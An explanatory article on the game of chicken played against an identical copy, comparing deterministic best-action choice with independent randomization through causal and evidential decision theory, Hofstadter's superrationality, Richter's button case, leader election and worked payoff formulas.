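# Playing chicken against a copy of yourself: picking the best action versus randomizing

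## What does it mean to play chicken against a copy of yourself?

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player would rather go straight if the other swerves, but the worst outcome is for both to go straight. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers speed straight at each other and the first to swerve is the "chicken". Political scientists use the game to model nuclear brinkmanship. Biologists call the same game hawk–dove and use it to model contests between animals over something they cannot share.

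In chicken, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. This is difficult when both players run the same decision procedure on the same information, because they tend to do the same thing. If the procedure picks the single best action (argmax), both players swerve or both crash. If it outputs probabilities and each player randomizes independently, they can act differently, but sometimes both go straight and crash. We can calculate whether the gains outweigh the crashes, but philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether higher payoffs show that a procedure is more rational.

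Hofstadter (1985) gives an everyday example of the difficulty in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns. Two music lovers with the same taste are choosing between two good concerts on the same night. Each wants to hear the better one and have the other person go to the second and report on it. The closer their tastes, the more useful such a report would be, but the less likely it is that either will go to the second concert.

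### The payoffs

A player's payoff is R if both players swerve, T for going straight against a swerver, S for swerving against a driver who goes straight, and P in a crash. The game is chicken when T > R ≥ S > P. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, gives T, R, S and P the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, and notes that the game is close to the prisoner's dilemma, since swapping the two lowest payoffs turns one into the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting, the selfish move, gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In chicken, the best move depends on the other player, because going straight is best against a swerver and swerving is best against a driver who goes straight.

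In the running example, T = 1, R = S = 0.8 and P = 0. Each cell shows what the player who picks the row receives.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | R = 0.8 | S = 0.8 |
| **Go straight** | T = 1 | P = 0 |

Swerving is the safe move, worth 0.8 whatever the other player does. Going straight is worth 1 if the other player swerves and 0 if the two crash. Their combined payoff is 1.8 if exactly one goes straight, 1.6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. With Fourny's payoffs, by contrast, the total is 4 whether one player swerves or both do.

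### Expected utility and the Nash probability

The payoffs are utilities, which measure how much a player wants each outcome. Fourny needs only their order, but their size also matters when outcomes depend on chance. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues for judging actions this way because a sensible rule should consider every possible outcome, not only the best, worst or most likely one, and should give more weight to more probable outcomes.

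Let q be the probability that the other driver goes straight. Going straight has an expected utility of (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0, which is 1 − q. Swerving has an expected utility of 0.8 whatever q is. So an agent that maximises expected utility goes straight if it thinks q is below 20%, and swerves if it thinks q is higher.

An agent that makes this comparison and picks the better action performs argmax over actions. It has two options, "straight" and "swerve". Argmax over policies is the same operation on a longer list of whole rules for acting, including rules like "throw a die and go straight on a six". A rule that assigns probabilities to actions and lets a random device choose is called a mixed strategy. The standard example is rock–paper–scissors, where any fixed choice loses to an opponent who foresees it, so the usual advice is to play each move with probability one third.

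A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. Chicken has three. In two of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and neither regrets it: the swerver would only cause a crash by changing, and the other would give up the top payoff. The third involves chance. If the other driver goes straight with exactly the probability at which both actions pay the same, a player has nothing to gain from any change, and if both drivers use that probability they are in equilibrium. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives the Nash probability in general form:

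q = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P))

T − R is what a player gains by going straight against someone who swerves, and S − P is what they lose by going straight against someone who also goes straight. In the running example, the Nash probability of going straight is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2. A worse crash lowers this probability. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the drivers get 0 each if both swerve and −10 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. The Nash probability is therefore 0.1.

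If both drivers in the running example go straight with probability 0.2, independently of each other, both swerve 64% of the time, one swerves and the other does not 32% of the time, and they crash in the remaining 4%. Each driver's average is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.8, which is 0.8. That is precisely what a driver gets by always swerving. It has to be, because at the Nash probability both actions pay the same, and swerving pays 0.8. So the equilibrium mixture earns nothing over plain caution, although it does produce some crashes. (The probability that pays most when every copy uses it is a different and lower number.)

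Players may not end up in an equilibrium even if both know the payoffs and know each other to be rational. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the argument that they will seems to need a further assumption, that each player can replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its end point. This is a strong assumption for ordinary players, but copies satisfy it by construction. It helps them little in chicken, because the two equilibria without chance require one driver to swerve and the other to go straight, while copies who reason identically from the same starting point reach the same decision. Only in the third equilibrium do both players use the same strategy, and they need a source of randomness, such as a coin, to reach it.

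### Three kinds of copy

A copy is another agent that runs the same decision procedure on the same inputs. The inputs matter as well as the procedure. A chess program plays different moves in different positions, and two drivers with the same procedure might act differently if one dashboard were labeled "northbound" and the other "southbound", and the procedure used the label. Even when the procedure and inputs are the same, whether the copies act alike can depend on where they get their randomness.

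A deterministic duplicate is the copy whose choices are most tightly tied to the original's. The blog post *Ah, sh, push it!*, which deals with a related puzzle, describes two players who are atom-for-atom copies in perfectly identical situations in a deterministic universe. They always act the same way, so in the running example they get either 0.8 each or nothing each. A mixed strategy can't produce any other result, because the duplicates have no true randomness to use. If one tosses a coin and sees heads, so does the other.

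Copies with a shared coin can randomize, but they always get the same result, as when two programs take their random numbers from the same list. Suppose they go straight with probability 0.2. They both swerve 80% of the time and crash the other 20%, so each averages 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Someone watching only one car would see exactly the behaviour of the Nash mixture. But the two cars never make different choices, so any chance of going straight lowers both players' average payoff.

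Independent coins are random devices whose results are unrelated, as when each program reads electrical noise from its own hardware. The procedure still gives both copies the same probability, but their coins can land differently. At a probability of 0.2, this produces the 64%, 32% and 4% worked out above, and an average of 0.8 instead of 0.64. The decision procedure is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the coins are independent.

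### Causal and evidential evaluation

To perform argmax over actions, an agent has to score actions that it may never take. It is not obvious how to do this when the other driver is a copy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, contrasts two characters. Alexei treats the universe as a function and picks the action that returns the highest reward when fed into it. Emmy has no such function because she is inside the environment, and her action is just another fact about it. A driver who faces a copy is in Emmy's position. To score "straight", the driver must suppose that it goes straight, and the score then depends on what the copy is assumed to do under that supposition.

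In causal evaluation, the agent treats the copy's behaviour as fixed, because the copy is in a different car and the agent's decision can't affect it. The agent should therefore use the same estimate of that behaviour for both actions. If the agent thinks the copy is 10% likely to go straight, then going straight scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and swerving scores 0.8, so the agent should go straight. Causal decision theory is the view that rational agents choose by scores of this kind.

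Evidential evaluation scores an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action, including what a copy will do. A deterministic copy makes the same choice as the agent, so going straight scores 0 and swerving scores 0.8, which means the agent should swerve.

Hofstadter uses two schoolchildren to show that the evidential sum need not involve a belief in telepathy, though it can look that way. The children live in distant counties, and each divides 507 by 13. A child who gets 39 can expect the other to have 39 too. If she finds a mistake and corrects her answer, she also changes her mind about what the other child wrote, without supposing that the other child's paper has changed. Defenders of causal evaluation can accept this. They agree that the agent's choice is good evidence about the copy's choice, but deny that such evidence is a reason to act. Their own method also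 has a difficulty, because its recommendation depends on an estimate of the copy's behaviour that may no longer hold once the agent accepts the recommendation. If an agent that knows it has a duplicate takes the advice to go straight, it must now expect the duplicate to go straight too. That makes q equal to 1, and the same causal calculation then favours swerving.

How much an agent's action reveals about its copy depends on the kind of copy. If the two use independent coins, an agent that settles on a probability of 0.2 learns that its copy has settled on 0.2 too, but it learns nothing more when its own coin comes up "straight". If they share a coin, the result also reveals what the copy will do, just as an agent's choice does when the two are duplicates.

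### Earnings and rationality

Hofstadter introduced the problem of like-minded players to a wide public in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column. He argued that ideal reasoners in the same situation must all reach the same answer and should choose with that in mind, which he called superrationality. Near the end, he added that such players might sometimes do better to throw a die. Demski notes in an entry on superrationality for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that Hofstadter never published a full theory of it. In philosophy, Reed Richter discussed the problem in papers he wrote in the mid-1980s. In one of his cases, two people in separate rooms do best if exactly one of them pushes a button. From about 2010, researchers on artificial agents studied the problem for programs that reason about their own code, which can easily meet copies of themselves because anyone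 can run a program twice.

All of them face two questions: which procedure earns more when it plays against itself, and does earning more make it the better procedure? On the second question, Richter (1985), in *Rationality, group choice and expected utility*, rejected the seemingly commonsense principle that if an agent knows it would be better off doing A than B, then A is the more rational choice. Kelley (1988), in *Reflections on deliberative coherence*, agreed with Richter about what to do in one of the button cases but denied that the case was a counterexample to causal decision theory.

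The same disagreement arises in an older and better-known case, Newcomb's problem, which *Riches and Rationality* presents as a conversation between two contestants, Erica and Chloe. Each can take either a closed box alone or the closed box plus $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a predictor who is right 90% of the time foresaw that the contestant would take it alone, and otherwise it is empty. Erica takes only the closed box and leaves with $1 million, while Chloe takes both and leaves with $1,000. Erica defends her choice by its expected value, which on evidential reasoning is $900,000, compared with $101,000 for taking both. Chloe argues that the extra $1,000 is worth taking whatever the predictor foresaw.

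Chloe's complaint applies to two copies that always swerve. Each gets 0.8, which is much better than a crash, but a critic can still tell either copy that the other was going to swerve anyway, so it would have gotten 1 by going straight.

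## What happens when both copies simply pick the best action?

Two drivers who run the same deterministic procedure on the same inputs compute the same scores for "straight" and "swerve", so they pick the same action. If the scores tie, both drivers use the same tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first option in the list, and still pick the same action. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the copy thinks just as long and reaches the same answer.

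So the copies can reach only two of the four cells in the payoff table, the ones where both swerve or both go straight. They cannot get the combined payoff of 1.8, which requires exactly one of them to go straight.

In a 2008 blog post, *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, Schwarz describes a related game in which the copies miss out on more. Two players each choose option 1 or option 2. They get 2 each if they choose differently, 1 each if both choose option 2, and nothing if both choose option 1. Perfect duplicates in a deterministic universe can get only 1 each or nothing. One of Schwarz's readers suggested tossing a coin, which seems to average 1.25 each, but then noticed that the duplicates' coins would land the same way. The duplicates therefore do best by choosing option 2, though it is harder to say what reasoning should lead them to it.

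### The superrational answer

Hofstadter's answer is to compare only the outcomes that like-minded players can reach. He developed it for a prisoner's dilemma in which he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as their move against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector who met a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would collect $57 if everyone chose C and $19 if everyone chose D.

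Hofstadter argued that if reasoning settles what to do, it settles it for everyone in the same position, since a valid argument is valid for all of them. So either all the rational players send C or all of them send D. A player who sees this should choose C, because she gets $57 if they all send C and $19 if they all send D. She also has to rely on the others to see this, and on their relying on everyone else to see it, and so on. Hofstadter calls reasoners who rely on each other in this way superrational.

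In chicken, the same steps lead a superrational driver to compare R with P. Each driver gets 0.8 if both swerve and 0 if they crash, so a superrational driver swerves. T and S don't affect this choice, so a superrational driver with only these two options would swerve even if the payoff for going straight against a swerver were 1,000.

Fourny turned this reasoning into a formal definition for symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and swapping the players just swaps their payoffs. A "Hofstadter equilibrium" is an outcome in which all players use the same strategy and no other such outcome gives them a higher payoff. The comparison with the Nash equilibrium below uses Fourny's examples and leaves out strategies that use chance. In the coordination game, two people want to eat together and both prefer pizza to sushi.

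| Game | Nash equilibria | Hofstadter equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | Both choose pizza; both choose sushi | Both choose pizza |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Chicken | One swerves, the other goes straight | Both swerve |

Chicken is the only one of these games where copies can't reach any of the Nash equilibria in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two definitions give different outcomes on the diagonal, and copies could reach either one.

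Swerving is harder to justify by assuming that the players predict each other perfectly. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) assumes that players would be rational and predict each other correctly whatever they did. Its method removes every outcome that gives some player less than that player could guarantee, then repeats the test on the remaining outcomes until at most one is left. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves mutual cooperation. In chicken, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the first round removes the crash, because swerving guarantees at least 1. Once the crash is ruled out, going straight looks safe to each driver, since it now guarantees 3. No outcome gives both drivers 3, so the next round removes everything else. Fourny acknowledges that some games have no equilibrium of this kind.

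### Causal evaluation has no stable answer

A driver that uses causal evaluation has a similar problem. If it decides to go straight, it must expect its copy to do the same, and then swerving scores higher. But if it decides to swerve, it must expect the copy to swerve too, which makes going straight the better choice.

The driver is indifferent between going straight and swerving only if it believes the copy will go straight with the Nash probability, 0.2. But the driver can't keep that belief once it has chosen, because a deterministic copy either goes straight or swerves, and the driver learns which by making its own choice. Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it still looks best assuming one has made it. In chicken against a deterministic copy, neither action is ratifiable under causal evaluation.

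Hofstadter describes a game in which beliefs about like-minded players keep moving in one direction. Twenty people each have a button. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. Otherwise, those who push get $100 and the rest get nothing. A slight doubt about the others is a reason to push, and a player who feels that doubt must suppose that the others feel it too, which is a stronger reason to push. This "reverberant doubt", as Hofstadter calls it, grows until everyone pushes and nobody has a reason to change, whereas in chicken the beliefs never settle.

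Schwarz explains why causal evaluation holds a duplicate's action fixed, which may seem wrong when the duplicate is perfect. Suppose both duplicates in his game choose option 2, and ask what would have happened if one of them, Row, had chosen option 1. On a common philosophical account, the answer depends on the possible world most like ours in which Row chooses option 1. In that world, a tiny miracle occurs in Row's brain. Nothing requires a second miracle in the brain of the other player, Column, so Column still chooses option 2, and Row gets 2 instead of 1. But if Row actually chooses option 1, there is no miracle, and Column chooses option 1 as well.

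Schwarz considers a repair that counts only the worlds Row thinks might be actual. Row is certain that the players will act alike, so only the two outcomes on the diagonal remain, and option 2 has the better one. But the repair has a consequence that most defenders of causal decision theory reject. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem never errs, the repair also favours taking only the closed box, since the contestant would be certain that the closed box is empty if they take both. Schwarz finds it more obvious that the duplicates should choose option 2 than that the contestant should leave the $1,000 behind.

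### Richter's button case

A month later, Schwarz found the same kind of puzzle, with much higher stakes, in Richter's papers. As *Ah, sh, push it!* retells it, you and another person, X, sit in separate rooms, each with a button. If you both push, you each get 10 euros. If only one of you pushes, you each get 100 euros. If neither of you pushes, you each lose 1,000 euros. Most people would probably push, because pushing guarantees them at least 10 euros.

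Schwarz first supposes that X is your deterministic duplicate. On evidential evaluation, you should push, because if you push, X does too, which is worth 10, and if you don't, neither does X, which is worth −1,000. On causal evaluation, the answer depends on the probability z you assign to X pushing. Pushing is worth 10z + 100(1 − z) = 100 − 90z, and not pushing is worth 100z − 1,000(1 − z) = 1,100z − 1,000. The two are equal when z = 110/119, or about 0.924 (Schwarz gives 0.925).

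| Probability that X pushes | Value of pushing | Value of not pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −1,000 |
| 0.5 | 55 | −450 |
| 0.924 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

You should push unless you are more than about 92% sure that your duplicate, X, will push. If you settle on pushing, you become certain that X will push too, and then not pushing looks better by 90 euros. If you settle on not pushing, you become certain that X won't push either, and then pushing looks better by 1,100 euros. Some philosophers conclude that in unstable cases like this, where settling on either option makes the other look better, every option is equally rational, or equally irrational. Schwarz rejects that view because it seems plain to him that you ought to push.

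Evidential evaluation easily handles the case where X is your duplicate, but it runs into a problem in Schwarz's second version, where X may or may not be your copy. All you know is that X is ideally rational and is certain that you are too. Suppose it isn't irrational to leave the button alone. Then X might well leave it alone, and if the chance of that is more than about 8%, it is irrational for you to do the same. So leaving the button alone must be irrational. But then X is sure to push, so you would get 100 euros by irrationally leaving the button alone and only 10 by rationally pushing it.

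Richter accepted something like this conclusion, but to Schwarz it sounds more like a proof that one of the assumptions is false. He proposes calling a decision "practically rational" if it maximises expected payoff given the agent's beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. On this definition, an irrational act can't have the higher expected payoff. The definition also blocks the argument that not pushing is always irrational, because someone who is certain that X will push maximises expected payoff by not pushing. That person's beliefs may be very strange, particularly if X is a duplicate and the person is planning not to push. Schwarz thinks not pushing seems crazy because anyone who doesn't push is either failing to maximise expected payoff or overconfident about X.

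The difficulty is now what a reasonable person should believe about X. Suppose there is a correct probability z that X will push, which every ideally rational person shares. If z is below 0.924, every such person will push, so z should have been 1. If z is above 0.924, none of them will, so z should have been 0. At exactly 0.924 there is no contradiction, but nothing about X's reasons makes X push 92.4% of the time, so it is hard to see why anyone should believe that X will. The belief would make sense if X used a random device to push with that probability.

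### Can an agent know that it will push?

Richter found the post in July 2008 and replied in the comments. He asked why you can't be confident that you and your clone are both rational, both want at least the 10 euros and will both push. Suppose the two of you have done this 1,000 times and have both pushed every time. When you feel the urge to collect your 10 euros, you can be confident that your clone feels it too. But if you are confident that your clone will push, the causal calculation favors not pushing. Richter concluded that if you know you will push, and push anyway, you have given up simple causal decision theory as a definition of rational choice.

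Schwarz agreed with the reasoning but drew the opposite lesson. If we want to keep simple causal decision theory, we can't assume that a rational agent can be both confident and reflective about what it will do in this case. He didn't think this was so bad. The more confident you are that you will push, the more confident you should be that not pushing would be better, and it seems right that this should incline you not to push. A reflective agent can only settle on a probability of about 0.925.

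Richter's 1,000 rounds make this hard to accept as an account of what the players should believe. If each player pushed with a probability of 0.924, we would expect each to have refused about 76 times, but neither has refused once. But two agents who used simple causal evaluation and learned from experience wouldn't have built up such a record, because either would have stopped pushing once she was more than 92.4% sure that the other would push. The players in the example can be confident because they already decide in some other way, which is close to what Richter was arguing.

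Schwarz also admitted a weakness in his own position. You eventually have to act, and then you become certain of what you are doing. If you have been reflective up to that moment, the causal calculation rates pushing and risking the loss of 1,000 euros equally. Schwarz thought there was "certainly something bad about this". He knew of two possible responses, appealing to randomization or treating decision theory as a theory of rational belief about actions, but felt that both changed the subject.

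### The twins objection

Most game theorists would object to the superrational argument much earlier, at the step from "my copy and I will act alike" to "so I should pick the best outcome in which we act alike". Sidney Nagel, one of Hofstadter's twenty friends, lost sleep over the letter and then defected, reasoning that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does".

Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, compares this kind of argument to a question his mother used to ask when he misbehaved: suppose everybody behaved like that? He thinks Kant's turning the question into a moral principle makes it no better as a guide to rational choice. In a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore calls the argument for cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma the "Symmetry Fallacy" and credits it to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. He has also called it the fallacy of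 the twins. Identical twins who reason well will make the same choice, but it doesn't follow that if one chose differently, the other would too. If their choices were tied together like that, there would be only one decision to make, and it would no longer be a two-player game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, copies can follow the advice that comes with the objection. Both should defect, and when both do, neither could have done better by choosing differently alone. In chicken, if both drivers accept the complaint that going straight would have been better, they crash. Without a coin or some difference between the drivers, a critic can't offer them a better plan than both swerving. The complaint about control may still be correct, but it doesn't give the copies a reason not to swerve.

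Hofstadter replies that the superrational player never claims to control anyone. He imagines the other players' answers lying in sealed envelopes on your desk. If you defect because your choice can't change what is inside, you are assuming that your reasoning has nothing to do with theirs. If it is good reasoning, they have already followed it. Hofstadter concedes that "choose" is misleading here, since the players are working out an answer, like his schoolchildren with their sum. Fourny describes a thought experiment by Richard Shiffrin and colleagues that supports the reply. One person decides for both players in turn, taking a drug in between that erases her memory of the first decision. If she were deciding for both cars in a game of chicken, it would be odd for her to go straight because the other driver was bound to swerve. A critic could still insist that the first decision is fixed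 by the time she makes the second.

The reply also depends on how alike the players are, and Hofstadter's friends were not very alike. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector made $43 and each cooperator $15. One of them, Scott Buresh, felt drawn to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed he was typical, predicted that six or seven people would cooperate, and concluded that he should defect. His prediction was right, and defecting made him more money. If the letters had gone to twenty copies of Buresh, all of them would have made the same prediction and defected, and each would have received $19. Hofstadter's argument is much stronger for copies than it was for his friends, because a copy can't decide to defect without the others doing the same.

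### The same obstacle in computer networks

Computer scientists call this obstacle the leader election problem. A group of connected processors has to pick one member as leader, and each processor has to end up knowing whether it is the leader. Chicken between copies is much like leader election with two processors, where the leader goes straight and the other swerves.

Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe Dana Angluin's 1980 result that no single program can run on every processor of a ring of arbitrary size and pick a unique leader in finite time. Her argument uses a ring of four identical processors, in which opposite processors are always in the same state. If one decides that it is the leader, so does the one opposite. Either the ring gets two leaders or the program never finishes.

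*Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes by Aspnes, gives a short general proof that in a deterministic system, no processor can become leader alone if every processor is equivalent to at least one other. Two processors are equivalent if they run the same code and each neighbour of one is equivalent to the corresponding neighbour of the other. The proof assumes that equivalent processors start in the same state and that all processors work in step. If equivalent processors are in the same state at the start of a round, they send the same messages, so they also receive the same messages from their neighbours and move to the same new state. They therefore remain in the same state after every round, so if one becomes leader, its equivalents do too.

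The proof also covers communication, which the argument about the two cars left out. Talking over the radio doesn't help the drivers choose who will swerve if they start out alike and their messages travel at the same speed, because each hears "I'll go straight, you swerve" just as it finishes saying it, and both react in the same way. If messages travel at uneven speeds, a delay may make the copies act differently, but a designer can't count on that. Processors with different identity numbers can use the rule that the highest number wins. For processors without them, Itai and Rodeh give each one an independent source of random numbers. Their programs could run forever, but on average they finish in finite time.

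## When does randomizing beat the best single action, and by how much?

In chicken, drivers who are copies can flip independent coins, just as Itai and Rodeh's processors use random numbers. Suppose both drivers run a procedure that tells each to go straight with probability p. The procedure can pick any p from 0 (always swerve) to 1 (always go straight), but both drivers will use the same p. Finding the best p is a case of argmax over policies.

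### The average payoff

Both drivers swerve with probability (1 − p)² and crash with probability p². The chance that the first goes straight while the second swerves is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. Multiplying each probability by its payoff gives a driver's average:

V(p) = (1 − p)²R + p(1 − p)(S + T) + p²P

S and T appear only as a sum because each driver is as likely to swerve alone as to go straight alone. In the running example, the formula becomes V(p) = 0.8 + 0.2p − p².

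| Probability of going straight | Both swerve | Exactly one goes straight | Crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 0.8075 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.81 |
| 0.2 (Nash probability) | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The drivers do best when each goes straight with probability 0.1, which gives an expected payoff of 0.81. That is only 0.01 more than always swerving, the best single action. Doubling the probability to 0.2 removes the whole gain, because crashes become four times as common while the useful outcome, where exactly one driver goes straight, becomes less than twice as common.

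### The condition for mixing

To see when this works in other games, subtract R, the payoff if both always swerve, from V(p):

V(p) − R = p × [(1 − p)(S + T − 2R) − p(R − P)]

Assume that R is at least as large as P, as it always is in chicken. If S + T is no more than 2R, neither part of the bracket can be positive, so mixing never helps. If S + T is more than 2R, the bracket is positive when p is small enough, so some amount of mixing beats always swerving. The best common probability and the gain over R are then:

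p* = (S + T − 2R) / (2(S + T − R − P))

gain = (S + T − 2R)² / (4(S + T − R − P))

S + T is the two drivers' combined payoff when only one swerves, and 2R is their combined payoff when both swerve. So copies should randomize exactly when the pair would be better off with one of them going straight. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* explains that theorists usually add the condition that 2R exceeds T + S to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because otherwise the players would do better by taking turns to defect. Copies who play chicken once can't take turns, so randomizing is an imperfect substitute.

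Chicken doesn't always meet the condition that T − R, the amount a driver gains by going straight against a swerver, exceeds R − S, the amount the swerver loses when the other driver goes straight. In the running example the swerver loses nothing, which favours mixing. The two amounts are equal in Fourny's game, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and in the version from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, with a crash payoff of −10. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, use the latter payoffs and find that V(p) = −10p², so copies should never go straight.

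The condition doesn't depend on the crash payoff, P. A crash requires both copies to go straight, while the useful outcome requires only one to, so a low enough probability of going straight, p, makes crashes as rare as they need to be. But P does affect the size of the gain. If a crash in the running example had a payoff of −100 instead of 0, the best p would be about 1 in 1,000 and the gain would be about 0.0001. Any p above about 0.002 would be worse than always swerving. With a crash that bad, a designer who was at all unsure of the payoffs would have little reason to randomize.

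With independent coins, the drivers also miss most of the possible gain. If exactly one driver always went straight, and each was equally likely to be that driver, they would average (S + T)/2, or 0.9 in the running example. Mixing raises the average only from 0.8 to 0.81, a tenth of the possible gain. In general, the possible gain is (S + T)/2 − R, and the fraction of it that mixing achieves always equals p*, the best common probability of going straight. Since p* can't be more than one half when R is at least P, copies with independent coins never get more than half of the gain they could get by reliably acting differently.

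### Why the Nash probability is too high

The Nash probability in chicken has the same expression, S + T − R − P, in its denominator, which makes the two easy to compare:

Nash probability = (T − R) / (S + T − R − P)

best common probability = ½ × [(T − R) − (R − S)] / (S + T − R − P)

Since R is at least S in chicken, the best common probability is at most half the Nash probability. The factor of one half appears because raising p makes both drivers more likely to go straight, so the chance of a crash grows faster than if only one of them changed. The R − S term appears because each driver sometimes swerves while the other goes straight. A driver choosing a best reply to a fixed opponent ignores both effects.

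Nash play gives the same expected payoff as always swerving in the running example. If S is below R, Nash play gives less, because a driver who swerves will sometimes get S instead of R.

In *How we cooperate … perhaps*, the economist John Roemer (2015) reaches the same formula while trying to explain human cooperation without assuming that people are altruistic. He suggests that people who see that they are all in the same situation ask which action they would most like everyone to take. He calls the result a simple Kantian equilibrium, and in chicken it is the best common probability. His players always choose the peaceful action if R is at least halfway between S and T, and otherwise they mix. Roemer also explains that, in general, this does at least as well as any Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, because that strategy is one of the common strategies his players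 have already compared.

He proves a stronger result for chicken, that no other pair of probabilities, even if the drivers use different ones, makes one driver better off without making the other worse off. In the running example, if one driver always went straight and the other always swerved, the first would get 1, but the second would get 0.8, which is less than the 0.81 from mixing.

People may or may not think in terms of Roemer's question, and a player who does so takes the risk that others won't. Copies don't take that risk, because they will use the same probability whether or not they think this way.

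### The same calculation in other games

The formula applies to any two-player symmetric game with two actions. In the table, R is the payoff when both players choose the action that is better for copies that can't randomize, and the probability is the chance of choosing the other action. In Richter's game, for example, R is the payoff when both push the button, and the probability is the chance of not pushing it.

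| Game | T, R, S, P | S + T − 2R | Both play the best single action | Best common probability | Payoff at that probability | Payoff in symmetric Nash play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, running example | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Chicken, costly to swerve alone | 7, 6, 2, 0 | −3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4.67 |
| Schwarz's puzzle | 2, 1, 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
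| Richter's button | 100, 10, 100, −1,000 | 180 | 10 | 0.076 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, strong temptation | 10, 3, 0, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Matching game | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 or 0.5 |

In the second chicken game, a driver who swerves alone gets 2 instead of 6, while the other driver gains only 1. Any chance of going straight therefore lowers the average payoff. The Nash probability of going straight is 1/3, and copies who used it would each average 1.33 less than if they always swerved.

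Randomizing helps the players in Schwarz's puzzle much more, because both benefit when they choose differently. If they randomize independently, each choosing option 1 a third of the time would give an expected payoff of 1.33, slightly more than the 1.25 from a fair coin.

In Richter's game, each copy should leave the button alone about 7.6% of the time. Both then push 85.4% of the time, exactly one pushes 14% of the time, and neither pushes 0.6% of the time. The cases where neither pushes lower the average by 5.7 euros, but it is still 16.8 euros, compared with 10 from always pushing. This calculation treats euros as utilities, so someone who would find a loss of 1,000 euros ruinous should leave the button alone less often.

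The best common probability of pushing is 92.4%, the same probability at which *Ah, sh, push it!* found that the two options have equal value under causal evaluation. The two probabilities match because both players always get the same payoff in this game, so S equals T and the formula for the best common probability reduces to the formula for the Nash probability. In chicken, they differ because one driver's gain comes partly at the other's expense.

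Like-minded players in a prisoner's dilemma don't always do best by cooperating every time. Hofstadter checked this for his own payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p², which rises up to p = 1, so randomizing doesn't help. He then left his readers to work out a version with a stronger incentive to defect. With the other payoffs unchanged, randomizing starts to help when T exceeds 6, and at T = 10 copies should defect a third of the time. Curry and Roemer (2012), in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, prove the general version. Full cooperation is best if S + T is no more than 2R. If it is more, players should cooperate with a probability below 1 but above one half.

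In the matching game, the players get 1 each if they do the same thing and nothing otherwise. Copies that pick a single action always match, so randomizing can only lower their average. At even odds they match half the time, and their average falls from 1 to 0.5. Applying the formula for p* without checking the condition would give these even odds, because the curve opens upward here and the formula finds its lowest point.

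Randomizing does better when the payoffs are reversed so that matching is penalized. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (2023) gives an example where two agents receive a penalty of 1 if they take the same action and no penalty otherwise. If they must use the same deterministic strategy, the penalty is always 1. If each independently chooses the first action with probability p, the expected penalty is p² + (1 − p)², which reaches its minimum of 0.5 at p = 0.5.

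That example depends on requiring the agents to use the same strategy. Without the requirement, one agent could take the first action and the other the second, and the cost would be zero. *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs* explains why randomizing can't help such a team. When all players get the same payoff, the result of a randomized joint strategy is a weighted average of the results of deterministic ones, so it can't be better than the best of them. Copies can gain from randomizing because they can't use the best deterministic plan, in which they do different things.

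### Why the payoff curve bends

V(p) peaks at 0.1, strictly between the two actions, even though the same point about averages seems to apply to a single driver. If the other driver's behaviour is fixed, randomizing between "straight" and "swerve" gives an average of the two actions' payoffs, so it can't beat the better one.

To see how both can be true, give the drivers separate probabilities. In the running example, a driver who goes straight with probability p, against another who does so with probability q, expects:

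0.8 + 0.2p − pq

With q fixed, the driver's expected payoff is a straight line in p. It is either highest at p = 0 or p = 1 or the same for every p, so a driver facing a fixed opponent never needs to randomize.

For copies, q always equals p, so the last term becomes −p² and the line becomes a curve. The payoff is still a straight line in each driver's own probability if the other's is held fixed, but copies can't change one probability without changing the other.

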